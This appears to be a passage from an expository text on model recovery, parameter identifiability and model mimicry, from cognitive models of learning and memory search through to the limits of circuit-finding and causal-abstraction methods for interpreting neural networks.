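Setting $b$ to 1 turns either of the two longer formulas into the short one. BIC penalizes both longer formulas equally, but $b$ affects them differently. In $(b+t)^{-a}$ it changes how much a person remembers at the start, and in $(1+bt)^{-a}$ it stretches or compresses time.

The parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method, which Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, measures flexibility by simulation instead. To compare models A and B, the researcher:

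1. picks parameter values for A and simulates a data set;
2. fits both A and B to it, and records how much better A fits than B;
3. repeats this many times, to get the range of differences to expect when A is true;
4. does the same with data from B;
5. fits both models to the real data, and checks whether the difference is more typical of data from A or from B.

Suppose A's log-likelihood is usually 6 to 14 points higher than B's when A generated the data, and from 1 point lower to 3 points higher when B did. A is the more flexible model, since it fits B's data about as well as B does, while B fits A's data badly. If A fits the real data better by 2 points, choosing the better fit would select A. Cross-fitting selects B, because a 2-point lead is typical for data from B and would be unusually small for data from A. The more the two ranges overlap, the more often cross-fitting will select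 the wrong model.

Step 1 does not specify where the parameter values come from. In the "data-informed" version, the researcher resamples the real data with replacement, fits the model to each resample and simulates from the fitted values. In the "data-uninformed" version, the values come from ranges fixed in advance. Schultheis and Naidu tested both versions with the forgetting models in 54 situations that varied the noise, the amount of data, how thoroughly the models were fitted and the number of simulations. The data-informed version rarely did better than choosing the model that fit better, and often did worse. Only the data-uninformed version corrected for flexibility.

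This seems to conflict with the advice to simulate the parameter values found in real data. One possible explanation is that when a flexible model is fitted to data from a simpler one, its parameters take values that make it imitate the simpler one. Data simulated from those values would then look much the same whichever model was true. The test also favored the data-uninformed version, because Schultheis and Naidu drew the true parameter values evenly from the same ranges it used, which a researcher with real data would have to guess.

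Schultheis and Naidu extended the method to more than two models by keeping every model's fit instead of a single difference in fit. With three models, each simulated data set becomes a point in three dimensions, and the researcher checks which model produced the points closest to the point for the real data. A simple version chooses the model that produced the largest share of the ten nearest points.

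### A winner that cannot do the task

All these methods rank models against each other, so the top-ranked model can still be plainly wrong. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in which a simulated participant learned from rewards in a task where the better option changed partway through. The candidate models were a habit model and a win-stay-lose-shift model, so the true model was not among them.

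The habit model fitted better than win-stay-lose-shift by every quantitative measure. A reward learner mostly repeats its choices, so predicting a repeat is usually correct, whereas win-stay-lose-shift reacts only to the last outcome. But the habit model does not use rewards, so it could never learn that the better option had changed, which is what the task was designed to test.

The standard fit hides this failure because it predicts each choice from the participant's actual earlier choices. When the participant switches, the habit model gets the switch wrong, but the new choices then enter its record and it soon predicts those instead. The remedy is to simulate the model from the start with its fitted parameter values, so that each choice depends on the model's own earlier choices, and then analyze the simulated data in the same way as the real data. The habit model never reverses in such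 a simulation, so the researcher should reject it. Its better fit still suggests that win-stay-lose-shift is missing something too.

A simulation can also show that a model is wrong by performing too well. Wilson and Collins invented a task with three pictures and three buttons, in which one button is right for two of the pictures, another is right for the third picture, and the last button is always wrong. A "blind" player who ignores the pictures can still be right two-thirds of the time. Wilson and Collins set up a second player, who looks at the pictures but chooses noisily, to score about the same.

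They then fitted the picture-using model to both players. It assigned higher probabilities to the blind player's choices than to the picture-using player's, but only because the blind player was more consistent. Simulation showed that this better fit was misleading. With the parameter values fitted to the blind player, the model learned the task much better than that player had, whereas with those fitted to the picture-using player, its learning curve roughly matched that player's.

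### When the true model is missing

A confusion matrix gives little information about what happens when none of the candidate models is correct, which is the normal situation in research on people. One way to study this situation is to generate data from a model and then remove that model from the candidates.

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested model recovery in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*. Their system, Auto-Psych, uses AI agents to write models of human judgment as computer programs, find where the best one fails, propose replacements and design experiments to choose among them. It starts with a few models from published research. For the recovery test, the researchers withheld one of these models, used it to simulate participants' answers, and checked whether the agents could rediscover it.

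The test covered three kinds of judgment: which of two series of coin flips looks more random, which object a speaker means, and which numbers belong with a given set. Because the agents write new programs instead of choosing from a list that includes the true model, Prystawski and colleagues measured how far the best new model's predictions were from those of the true model, which had been withheld, across every possible question. The new models' predictions were consistently closer than those of the best remaining published model.

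The agents might have succeeded partly because their language models were trained on text about the withheld theories. The researchers therefore also looked at four "alien" participants they had invented for the coin-flip task, such as one who finds a series more random the more heads it contains. Auto-Psych generally recovered these even more accurately, perhaps because they were simpler. This makes it less likely that prior exposure to the theories fully explains the agents' success.

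Close predictions are a weaker result than finding the same mechanism, because different programs can give nearly identical answers. The models that Auto-Psych recovered were also simpler than the ones it later proposed for real people. Its best model of human coin-flip judgments has 17 parameters for the group and another 6 for each participant, while none of the published models it started from has more than 7 in total. Prystawski and colleagues found they could remove some of this complexity without much loss, but most of it helped to predict people's answers. They did not test whether the system could recover a mechanism that complicated.

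### Known networks in place of a brain

Neuroscientists also compare models, but their candidates are often entire neural networks. They show the same images to an animal and to each network, and treat the network whose activations best match the neural recordings as the best model of the recorded brain region. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) is an early application of model recovery to this practice, with a network of known design in place of the brain.

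In a comparison of networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex, very different designs got nearly the same score in most brain areas. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the scoring method could not distinguish better models from worse ones.

The test used six image-recognition networks. Some were convolutional, applying the same small filters across the image. One was recurrent, feeding activity back into earlier steps. Another was a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different parts of the image. Each network served in turn as the "brain", and the candidates included a network of the same design, usually trained from a different random starting point. The recordings had no noise, and Han and colleagues recorded 3,000 units per layer, far more coverage than neuroscientists get from an animal.

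One standard method, linear regression, predicts each unit in the target from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. It usually picked the right design, but it failed for several layers in three of the six networks. It matched some layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network with no feedback connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got this result from an animal would have concluded that the brain area contained feedback connections.

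Another method, centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of responses and gives a high score if images that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other. The right design scored highest for every target tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Recording every unit widened the gap between right and wrong designs. The networks were easier to identify with photographs and synthetic objects than with textures and noise. Part of that difference may come from the number of images, since the texture set had only 135 and the others had at least 3,000.

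Han and colleagues then removed the exact design from the candidates and tested whether they could tell if the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. With centered kernel alignment, the groups showed no statistically significant difference for seven layers of ResNet34, a convolutional target, or seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. A researcher who had tried only one or two networks of each kind could easily have reached the wrong answer.

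The scores may not have much room to improve. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet trained from a different starting point. If a correct model scores no higher than that, we cannot find it by looking for a better score. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to which the candidate models should respond differently. For example, a network that connects every part of the image at once might respond to a combination of two distant shapes in a way that a network with only local connections could not.

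## Identifiability and model mimicry

A recovery test can fail because there is too little data, in which case a longer experiment will help. It can also fail because two explanations predict exactly the same behavior, in which case no number of plays on the slot machines will show which explanation is right.

Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, give the formal definition of identifiability. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. Call this probability distribution $P_\theta$. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions:

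$$\theta_1 \neq \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}$$

A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its parameters. It is practically identifiable if a realistic amount of noisy data determines them precisely enough for the researcher's purpose. Practical identifiability requires structural identifiability, because real data can't determine parameters that even unlimited, noise-free data would leave undetermined.

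### How much is a win worth?

The reward learner has a hidden assumption, which is that a win is worth exactly 1 to everyone. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, examine what happens without it. Let $\gamma$ be a player's reward sensitivity, the subjective worth of a win. The learning rule becomes

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\gamma r - V_{\text{old}})$$

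If both machines start with a value of 0, each $V$ is always $\gamma$ times the value $Q$ in the ordinary model. The softmax rule then gives

$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\gamma (Q_1 - Q_2)}}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ and the reward sensitivity $\gamma$ affect choices only through their product. (The paper prints a ratio, but its learning rule gives the product.) For example, one player might have a $\beta$ of 5 and a $\gamma$ of 1, and another a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 2. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first player values a machine at 0.3 after a first win and the second values it at 0.6, but both choose it again with probability 0.82. Their probabilities match on every later play too, so no number of choices can tell them apart. Larger prizes would not help, because $\gamma$ multiplies every prize. The learning rate remains identifiable.

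The machines' subjective values are as uncertain as the parameters. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) describes the general pattern. When changes in other parameters can fully offset a change in one, a model's internal variables may change, for example by a scaling factor, while its output stays the same.

Researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 1. This is harmless for predicting choices but can mislead anyone who interprets $\beta$. Patients with a lower fitted $\beta$ than healthy controls may choose more randomly, or they may care less about winning. *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder* used a model with both parameters. Because the two might not be separately identifiable, the researchers first estimated $\beta$ without reward sensitivity, then fixed it at the group average for everyone. In the slot-machine model, fixing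 $\beta$ this way would make every difference in consistency look like a difference in reward sensitivity.

Van Maanen and Miletić also show how such a convention can change a finding. In signal detection theory, a person reports a faint signal if the evidence for it exceeds some criterion. The criterion, the strength of the signal and the spread of the noise have no natural unit, so researchers fix one of them, normally the noise. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated responses from 20 participants whose criterion depended on an underlying trait, then analyzed the same responses with each of the three quantities fixed in turn. With the noise fixed, the trait correlated strongly with the criterion, as it should. With the signal strength fixed, the trait correlated most strongly with the noise. With the criterion fixed, the trait had only a weak, negative correlation with signal strength.

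An ordinary recovery test would miss this problem, just as it would miss a side bias. If the researcher lets $\gamma$ vary, the fit will recover both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ poorly, and very different pairs of fitted values will give the same maximum likelihood.

### Flat and nearly flat likelihoods

A profile likelihood can reveal such a tie. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time, and plots the highest likelihood reached. When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both free, the plot for $\beta$ is flat because refitting $\gamma$ can always keep the product the same. Preston and colleagues explain that a completely flat region around the maximum indicates structural unidentifiability, while a nearly flat one indicates poor practical identifiability.

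High values of $\beta$ produce a nearly flat plot even when $\gamma$ is fixed, as with the earlier players whose $\beta$ was 20 and 50. With the machines' values at 0.2 and 0.8, the researcher would need about half a million plays to expect even three mistakes from the player with $\beta = 20$, and would see practically none from the player with $\beta = 50$. If the values had instead settled at 0.45 and 0.55, the two players would pick the worse machine on 12 percent and 0.7 percent of plays, respectively, and a hundred plays would usually be enough to tell them apart.

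The same example shows the danger of ignoring a poorly identified parameter because the model predicts well. $\beta$ values of 20 and 50 give nearly identical predictions in the first experiment but different ones in the second. Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter that is unimportant in the original experiment can become critical when researchers use the model elsewhere.

Some models leave a few separate answers instead of a continuous range. Preston and colleagues give the example of a curve that is the sum of two decaying parts:

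$$f(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$$

Swapping $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ leaves the curve unchanged, so the model is not globally identifiable. It is still locally identifiable, because no nearby pair of values gives the same curve. A fitting program that starts near one answer will find that answer without indicating that the other exists.

Whether a model is identifiable also depends on what the researcher measures. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) gives the example of a two-compartment model, a kind pharmacologists use for drugs moving between the blood and other tissue. The model is globally identifiable from measurements of the central compartment, but only locally identifiable from measurements of the peripheral one.

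### One at a time or all at once

Model mimicry raises the same problem for whole models. The classic case is whether people search their memory serially, checking one item after another, or in parallel, checking them all at once. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) reviews the history. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg published measurements of how long people took to search short lists held in short-term memory. Response times rose in a nearly straight line as the list got longer, and Sternberg interpreted this as serial search.

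The argument was reasonable. If checking an item takes 40 ms on average, a serial searcher needs an average of 40, 80, 120 and 160 ms to check one, two, three and four items. A parallel searcher that checks every item at full speed, however many there are, finishes when the slowest check does. This takes longer on average with more items, but each added item adds less time. If checking times follow an exponential distribution, the averages are 40, 60, 73 and 83 ms. Sternberg's straight line ruled out this kind of parallel search, but not parallel search with limited capacity, in which checks slow down as items are added.

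Suppose the serial searcher works at rate $u$, so that the average time per item is $1/u$. With exponential times, the chance of finishing in the next moment is the same however long the searcher has already spent on the item. The parallel searcher has the same total capacity, $u$, and divides it equally among the items that remain. With $k$ items left, it works on each at rate $u/k$. The probability that a given item is still unfinished after a time $t$ is $e^{-ut/k}$, so the probability that all $k$ are still unfinished is

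$$\left(e^{-ut/k}\right)^k = e^{-ut}$$

The $k$ has canceled out. This is exactly the probability that the serial searcher is still working on its current item. Each time an item is done, the parallel searcher divides its capacity among the rest, and the same calculation applies to the next gap. At 40 ms per item, a search of four items goes like this:

| Items left | Average time per item at the parallel searcher's current speed | Average wait for the next completion, parallel | Average wait for the next completion, serial |
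|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |

Both searchers take $n/u$ on average to check $n$ items, or 160 ms for four. Their full distributions of search times are also identical, because each total is a sum of four independent gaps with the same distribution. More trials would therefore never distinguish the two searchers.

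Trials on which the searcher can stop early don't distinguish the two searchers either. In the simple serial model described in *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data*, a searcher who stops on finding the target checks an average of $(n+1)/2$ of the $n$ items. Response times therefore rise half as steeply with $n$ when the target is present as when it is absent. The capacity-sharing searcher is equally likely to finish the target first, second, third or fourth, so both searchers find it after an average of 100 ms.

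Townsend showed in 1971 that serial and parallel models could each mimic the other's response times as the number of items changed, and others noticed similar cases around the same time. Broader theorems followed in 1976 and 1977. Townsend stresses that this equivalence is purely mathematical, and that a parallel machine built of wires, gears or neurons would still operate differently from a serial one.

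Some researchers continued to call such searches serial because that seemed simpler. Townsend objects that which account seems simpler often depends on the theorist. With practice, for example, some searches become almost as fast for many items as for few, which suggests parallel processing. It may be simpler to suppose that a parallel process gained capacity than that a serial process became parallel. Townsend also warns that researchers who describe a search "as if serial" soon start to call it "serial".

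Flat response times distinguish serial from parallel models better than rising ones do. In *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, Townsend points out that serial and parallel models both easily produce rising response times, but no plausible serial process produces flat ones. The ambiguity still appears in recent research. *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* assumed that people sample two stimuli by switching between them, but reported that a parallel version makes identical predictions once its parameters are rescaled.

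### Slowing one check at a time

A different kind of experiment got around this problem. Suppose a participant has to check two items, one on the left and one on the right, before responding. Dimming either item slows only the check of that item, which researchers call selective influence. They measure the average response time for all four combinations of bright and dim items and test whether the delay from dimming both equals the sum of the delays from dimming each one alone.

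If each check takes an average of 40 ms for a bright item and 80 ms for a dim one, again with exponential times, the averages are:

| | Serial | Parallel, independent | Parallel, sharing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| One dim | 120 ms | 93 ms | 120 ms |
| Both dim | 160 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms |

The serial searcher's total is the sum of the two checks, so the effects are additive, and dimming an item adds 40 ms whether or not the other is dim. The independent parallel searcher waits for the slower check, so the effects are subadditive. Dimming one item adds 33 ms if the other is bright but only 27 ms if the other is dim, because the other check is then more likely to finish last. Townsend reports that all independent parallel processes have subadditive effects if every check has to finish before the response. If the first check to finish is enough, the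 effects are superadditive, meaning that dimming both items adds more than the sum of the separate delays.

The last column shows how much the test relies on its assumptions. The capacity-sharing searcher from the previous example also produces additive effects, because the total work is the same however the searcher divides it. Only the assumption of selective influence rules this searcher out, because dimming the left item makes the left check use its share of capacity for longer, which delays the right check as well. An additive result is therefore evidence for serial processing only if the researcher has good reason to think that slowing one check does not change the duration of the other.

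*A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) calls selective influence perhaps the most widely used assumption for distinguishing the two types of model, but it is hard to verify. *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks* (2018) points out that researchers usually cannot observe how long each check takes. They can confirm that dimming an item shifts the whole distribution of response times in the expected direction, but this may happen even if selective influence fails. The method also assumes that people don't search serially on some trials and in parallel on others.

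The checks don't have to be fully independent. A drowsy participant might be slow at both. *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures* (Zhang and Dzhafarov, 2015) extends the theory to processes that share a source of randomness. When that source is held at a particular value, each duration is a fixed number, and the conditions can be compared with simple arithmetic.

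A small experiment may also find additivity because it fails to detect an interaction. In the table, the independent parallel searcher departs from additivity by only 7 ms, while its individual search times have standard deviations of 45 to 90 ms. Detecting that departure with 80 percent power would take nearly 4,000 trials in each of the four conditions. This is a demanding case because exponential times are highly variable, but Townsend also questions the power of some published studies that found additivity.

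Townsend recommends combining several methods, including some that measure accuracy. In one accuracy method, participants see five items either all together for 200 ms or one after another for 200 ms each. A serial searcher has only about 40 ms per item when the items appear together, so it should be less accurate than when they appear one at a time. Two early studies that used this method supported parallel processing.

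Another method is to interrupt the search. A serial searcher should have at most one half-finished item, while a parallel searcher may have several, which could lead to several confusions between similar-looking letters. This could expose even the capacity-sharing searcher, though a searcher that switched rapidly between items would look the same. (Researchers can read a neural network's intermediate states directly, yet several explanations may still fit.)

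No single answer has emerged for all tasks. In the experiments Townsend reviews, people seemed able to compare simple patterns in parallel but had to handle complex ones serially.

### Do reaction-time models rule anything out?

The diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator both assume that the rate at which evidence grows varies from trial to trial, usually according to a normal distribution. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that without any restriction on the form of this variability, the models can exactly match any possible pattern of choices and response times.

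Suppose that in a simplified accumulator model, evidence grows in a straight line from 0 to a threshold of 1. If the participant responds after 0.5 seconds, the evidence must have grown at a rate of 2 per second. If the response takes 0.8 seconds, the rate must have been 1.25. The model can therefore reproduce any set of response times if the growth rate can take any value on each trial, and it also matches the choices if the losing response always has a slower rate. The diffusion model adds random noise to the evidence within each trial, but the same result holds if this noise can be arbitrarily small.

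The central idea, that evidence builds up to a threshold, therefore rules out no results by itself. The models' ability to rule results out depends in large part on the bell curve, which modelers had treated as a technical detail.

Jones and Dzhafarov also considered assumptions about which parameters an experiment changes. The only one that restricted the models was that telling people to favor speed or accuracy does not affect the growth rates. Suppose that asking for accuracy raises the threshold in the stripped-down accumulator from 1 to 1.5. If the growth rates stay the same, the whole distribution of response times must stretch by half, so 0.5 seconds becomes 0.75 and 0.8 becomes 1.2. Real data could contradict this prediction. But Jones and Dzhafarov considered the assumption theoretically questionable, and without it the accumulator could have a new set of growth rates for each instruction.

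They then translated both models, with their usual assumptions intact, into the Grice framework, in which evidence grows in a fixed way and the threshold varies. For example, a response after 0.5 seconds might come from a growth rate of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. This framework can also reproduce any data, so different models can be expressed in it and compared. The comparison showed that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator place only a few simple constraints on the data.

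Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014). They agreed that some assumptions of these models deserved more scrutiny, but found the main result "not surprising". They argued that a model whose parameters can have any distribution is infinitely complex and can therefore fit anything, and that nobody had proposed such a model in more than half a century.

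The reply is right that the models people actually use can fail, but it gives no reason to believe that the distributions are normal. When one of these models fits well, the evidence supports the model as a whole, including the assumed shape of its distributions. A rival model that assumes different shapes might fit equally well and give a different account of the mind.

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, tested whether more realistic limits would solve the problem. The distribution of growth rates had to have a single peak, instructions about speed could not affect the rates, and the diffusion model had to keep a minimum amount of noise. Jones asked whether accumulation starts from a different point on each trial, an assumption many modelers considered essential for fitting real data. A fast response might come from a head start or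 from a high growth rate.

Jones proved that the standard linear ballistic accumulator is equivalent to a version with no variation in starting point and a different distribution of growth rates. The same holds for the diffusion model when its noise is negligible. With more noise, the two versions still mimicked each other very closely in simulations based on real data, and response times and choices could not establish whether the starting point varies.

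### Breaking a tie

*Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) notes that structural and practical unidentifiability have different causes and remedies. To help tell which remedy a model needs, a researcher can repeat the recovery test with simulated data sets of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 plays. If the errors keep shrinking, more data will help, and the simulations indicate roughly how much. If the errors level off and the software is finding the maximum likelihood, the tie is probably exact for that experiment. Cross-fitting can do the same for two competing models by showing whether their simulated results overlap less as the data sets grow.

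Two models that make identical predictions in one experiment may make different predictions in another, as with interrupted searches. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can simulate both models under several designs and choose one where the predictions differ. In biology, the solution is often to measure an additional variable. The new experiment may need its own assumptions, such as selective influence, but researchers can sometimes check these separately.

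Other ties remain in every experiment of the kind available, so the researcher can resolve them only by adding an assumption. For $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the researcher can fix one or merge them into a single parameter, $\beta\gamma$. Merging is safer when the question allows it, because the choice data determine only the product.

An assumption can also make parameters identifiable without anyone noticing. Suppose both machines start with a value of 0.5 instead of 0. After a first win, the player with a $\beta$ of 5 and a $\gamma$ of 1 chooses that machine again with probability 0.68, and the player with a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 2 does so with probability 0.75. The two parameters are now identifiable, but only under the assumption that everyone begins with the same expectation on the same subjective scale. If that is false, the estimates may be precise but wrong.

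*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* describes two models that are hard to tell apart because their parameters can change over time. In one model, choices depend on reward and a fluctuating level of curiosity, and in the other they depend on reward and a fluctuating inverse temperature. If curiosity and inverse temperature can take any value on every trial, both models can be freely adjusted to fit the choices better, and the paper concludes that telling them apart is "essentially impossible". Limiting how fast each quantity can change would make the models easier to compare, but which one fits better might then depend on the limits. Repeating the comparison with looser and tighter limits would show whether it does.

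## When several explanations fit the same neural network

Full access to a network's weights and activations rules out many wrong explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will be left.

### Counting the explanations

XOR is one of the simplest tasks a network can learn. The network has to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. This hand-built network does it with four hidden units, each of which replaces any negative result with 0:

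| Inputs A, B | P = A + B | Q = A + B − 1 | R = A − B | S = B − A | Output = P − 2Q + R + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An output above 0.5 means yes. If a researcher deletes R and S, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is still right. The remaining units, P and Q, compute "at least one is on, but not both". Deleting P and Q instead gives the same outputs, because R and S compute "only A is on, or only B is on". Six of the 15 possible sets of units answer all four inputs correctly.

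In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made this kind of count for a network they had trained on XOR, which was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They followed two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks.

In the first strategy, the researcher looks for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then works out what each unit in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, or ways to label its units with logical operations such as AND and OR, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

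In the other strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm, looks for places in the network that could hold its intermediate variables, and tests each possibility with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect mappings between them and the network. Even a researcher who had guessed the right algorithm would not have known where the network carried it out.

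### Two kinds of tie

Several explanations can fit the same network for two different reasons. The first is **overdetermination**, in which the network contains more than one mechanism sufficient for the behavior. In the hand-built network, P and Q form one such mechanism, and R and S form another. Both pairs are real, so a researcher who reports only P and Q is correct but has missed the other mechanism. Ablation can mislead here because deleting either pair alone leaves every answer correct, which makes both pairs look unimportant. The backup heads in the "John and Mary" circuit cause a similar problem in a real language model.

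In **underspecification**, the evidence is too weak to choose between different explanations of the same parts. Suppose the network contains only P and Q. One researcher labels P "at least one input is on" and another labels it "the number of inputs that are on". Both labels fit all four inputs. An interchange intervention may not distinguish them either. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0, 1 but takes P's value from a run on 1, 1, which raises P from 1 to 2. Under the first label, nothing should change, because at least one input is on in both runs. The network does still answer yes, but its raw output doubles from 1 to 2, which only the counting label explains.

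A finer measurement settled that case, but when a network contains two mechanisms, no measurement can rule out either one. The count of 85 circuits doesn't show how many reflect real redundancy and how many are different descriptions of much the same computation.

### Would a larger network have fewer?

Spurious explanations are easy to find in a network trained on XOR. There are only four possible inputs and 16 yes/no functions of them, so part of the network could compute XOR by luck. This is less likely for a circuit in a language model, which has to give the right answer on a vast number of texts.

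Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, which is unsurprising because each added unit doubles the number of sets to consider. They found fewer when they trained one network on several tasks, perhaps because units that serve several purposes are harder to leave out or relabel. Large language models are both enormous and trained on a huge range of tasks, so the two trends conflict and neither can simply be extrapolated to them. Méloux and colleagues also examined a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, a task with far more than four inputs. They could search only part of this network but still found 3,209 valid circuits.

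Another response is to prefer the sparsest explanation, the one with the fewest units or connections. This would shorten the list, but in the hand-built network the two smallest circuits have two units each, so sparsity doesn't distinguish between them, and choosing either would hide the redundancy. There is also no general reason for training to produce the smallest circuit that could do the job. Like the penalties in BIC and AIC, a preference for sparsity can select the wrong explanation. Researchers can test whether it favors the right circuit by using networks whose circuits they know.

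### When the mapping does the work

The algorithm-first strategy depends on what counts as "a place in the network". The earliest interchange interventions swapped whole neurons, but a network may spread a variable across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations so that the variable may lie along one or a few of the new axes. The researcher can then swap only the values along those axes. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The percentage of matches on new examples is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

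A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of an interchange intervention doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions a suitable map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that each layer has, for every possible output, some pattern of activations that produces it.

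A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies three positive numbers, and one of its layers merely holds copies of them, $(a, b, c)$. The hypothesis is that this layer has already multiplied the first two, which is false. A researcher can nevertheless choose the map

$$(a, b, c) \rightarrow (ab,\; b,\; c)$$

and run the usual test. The network receives 1, 2, 3, which the map turns into (2, 2, 3). The researcher replaces the first entry with 20, its value for the inputs 4, 5, 6. Reversing the map turns (20, 2, 3) back into activations of (10, 2, 3), and the network multiplies these to get 60. This is exactly what the hypothesis predicts, since 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. The same will happen for every pair of inputs, because the map does the multiplication that the layer was supposed to have done.

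Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. With nonlinear maps, two candidate algorithms matched the network almost perfectly in every layer. With linear maps, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which on its own looks like a discovery about where the network holds the relevant variables. The match with a third algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

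They also used the "John and Mary" task with language models of four sizes. The two smallest never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them, and even models with random weights, with an algorithm for solving it. In the largest model, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's.

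Restricting the map to linear functions therefore restores some of the test's ability to fail, so it can again distinguish one layer from another and a trained model from an untrained one. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it can be too strict or too loose. For example, if the network above added its three numbers instead of multiplying them, a rotation would make a layer that only held copies of the numbers appear to contain the sum of the first two. Another rotation would do the same for the sum of the last two. Sutter and colleagues likewise saw linear maps score higher than the model's own accuracy in some cases, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

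Limiting the search to linear representations may also be too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, which a linear search would miss. It adds that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That is some evidence that linear searches are enough for those models, but researchers who search mainly with linear tools would be unlikely to find a nonlinear variable.

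Testing the map on new material is useful because a map that has memorized how to produce the right answers will usually fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Passing such a test, however, does not guarantee that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

### An illusion or a discovery?

Linear methods produced a dispute of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a direction in a network's activations can change the output in just the expected way even though the network doesn't use that direction. They illustrated this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units hold $x$, the second always holds 0, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$:

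| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction $h_1 + h_2$ patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The third unit carries the signal, so patching it works as expected. The result in the last row is surprising. That row patches the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, which the output ignores, because $h_2$ never changes in normal use. To raise the sum by 4, however, the patch adds 2 to each unit. The output does respond to $h_2$, so the extra 2 there adds 4 to the output.

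Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues had found the "John and Mary" circuit. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in two locations. One was an MLP layer, a block of neurons that the earlier study had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total through which a model's layers pass information to each other. The percentages show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with anything over 100 percent meaning that it preferred the wrong name on average:

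| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without the part that later steps ignore | 14% | 128% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 124% |

For the residual stream, "later steps" means the name mover heads. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect when the part that later steps ignore is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was an illusion like the one in the three-unit network, but that the direction in the residual stream was largely faithful to the model's computation.

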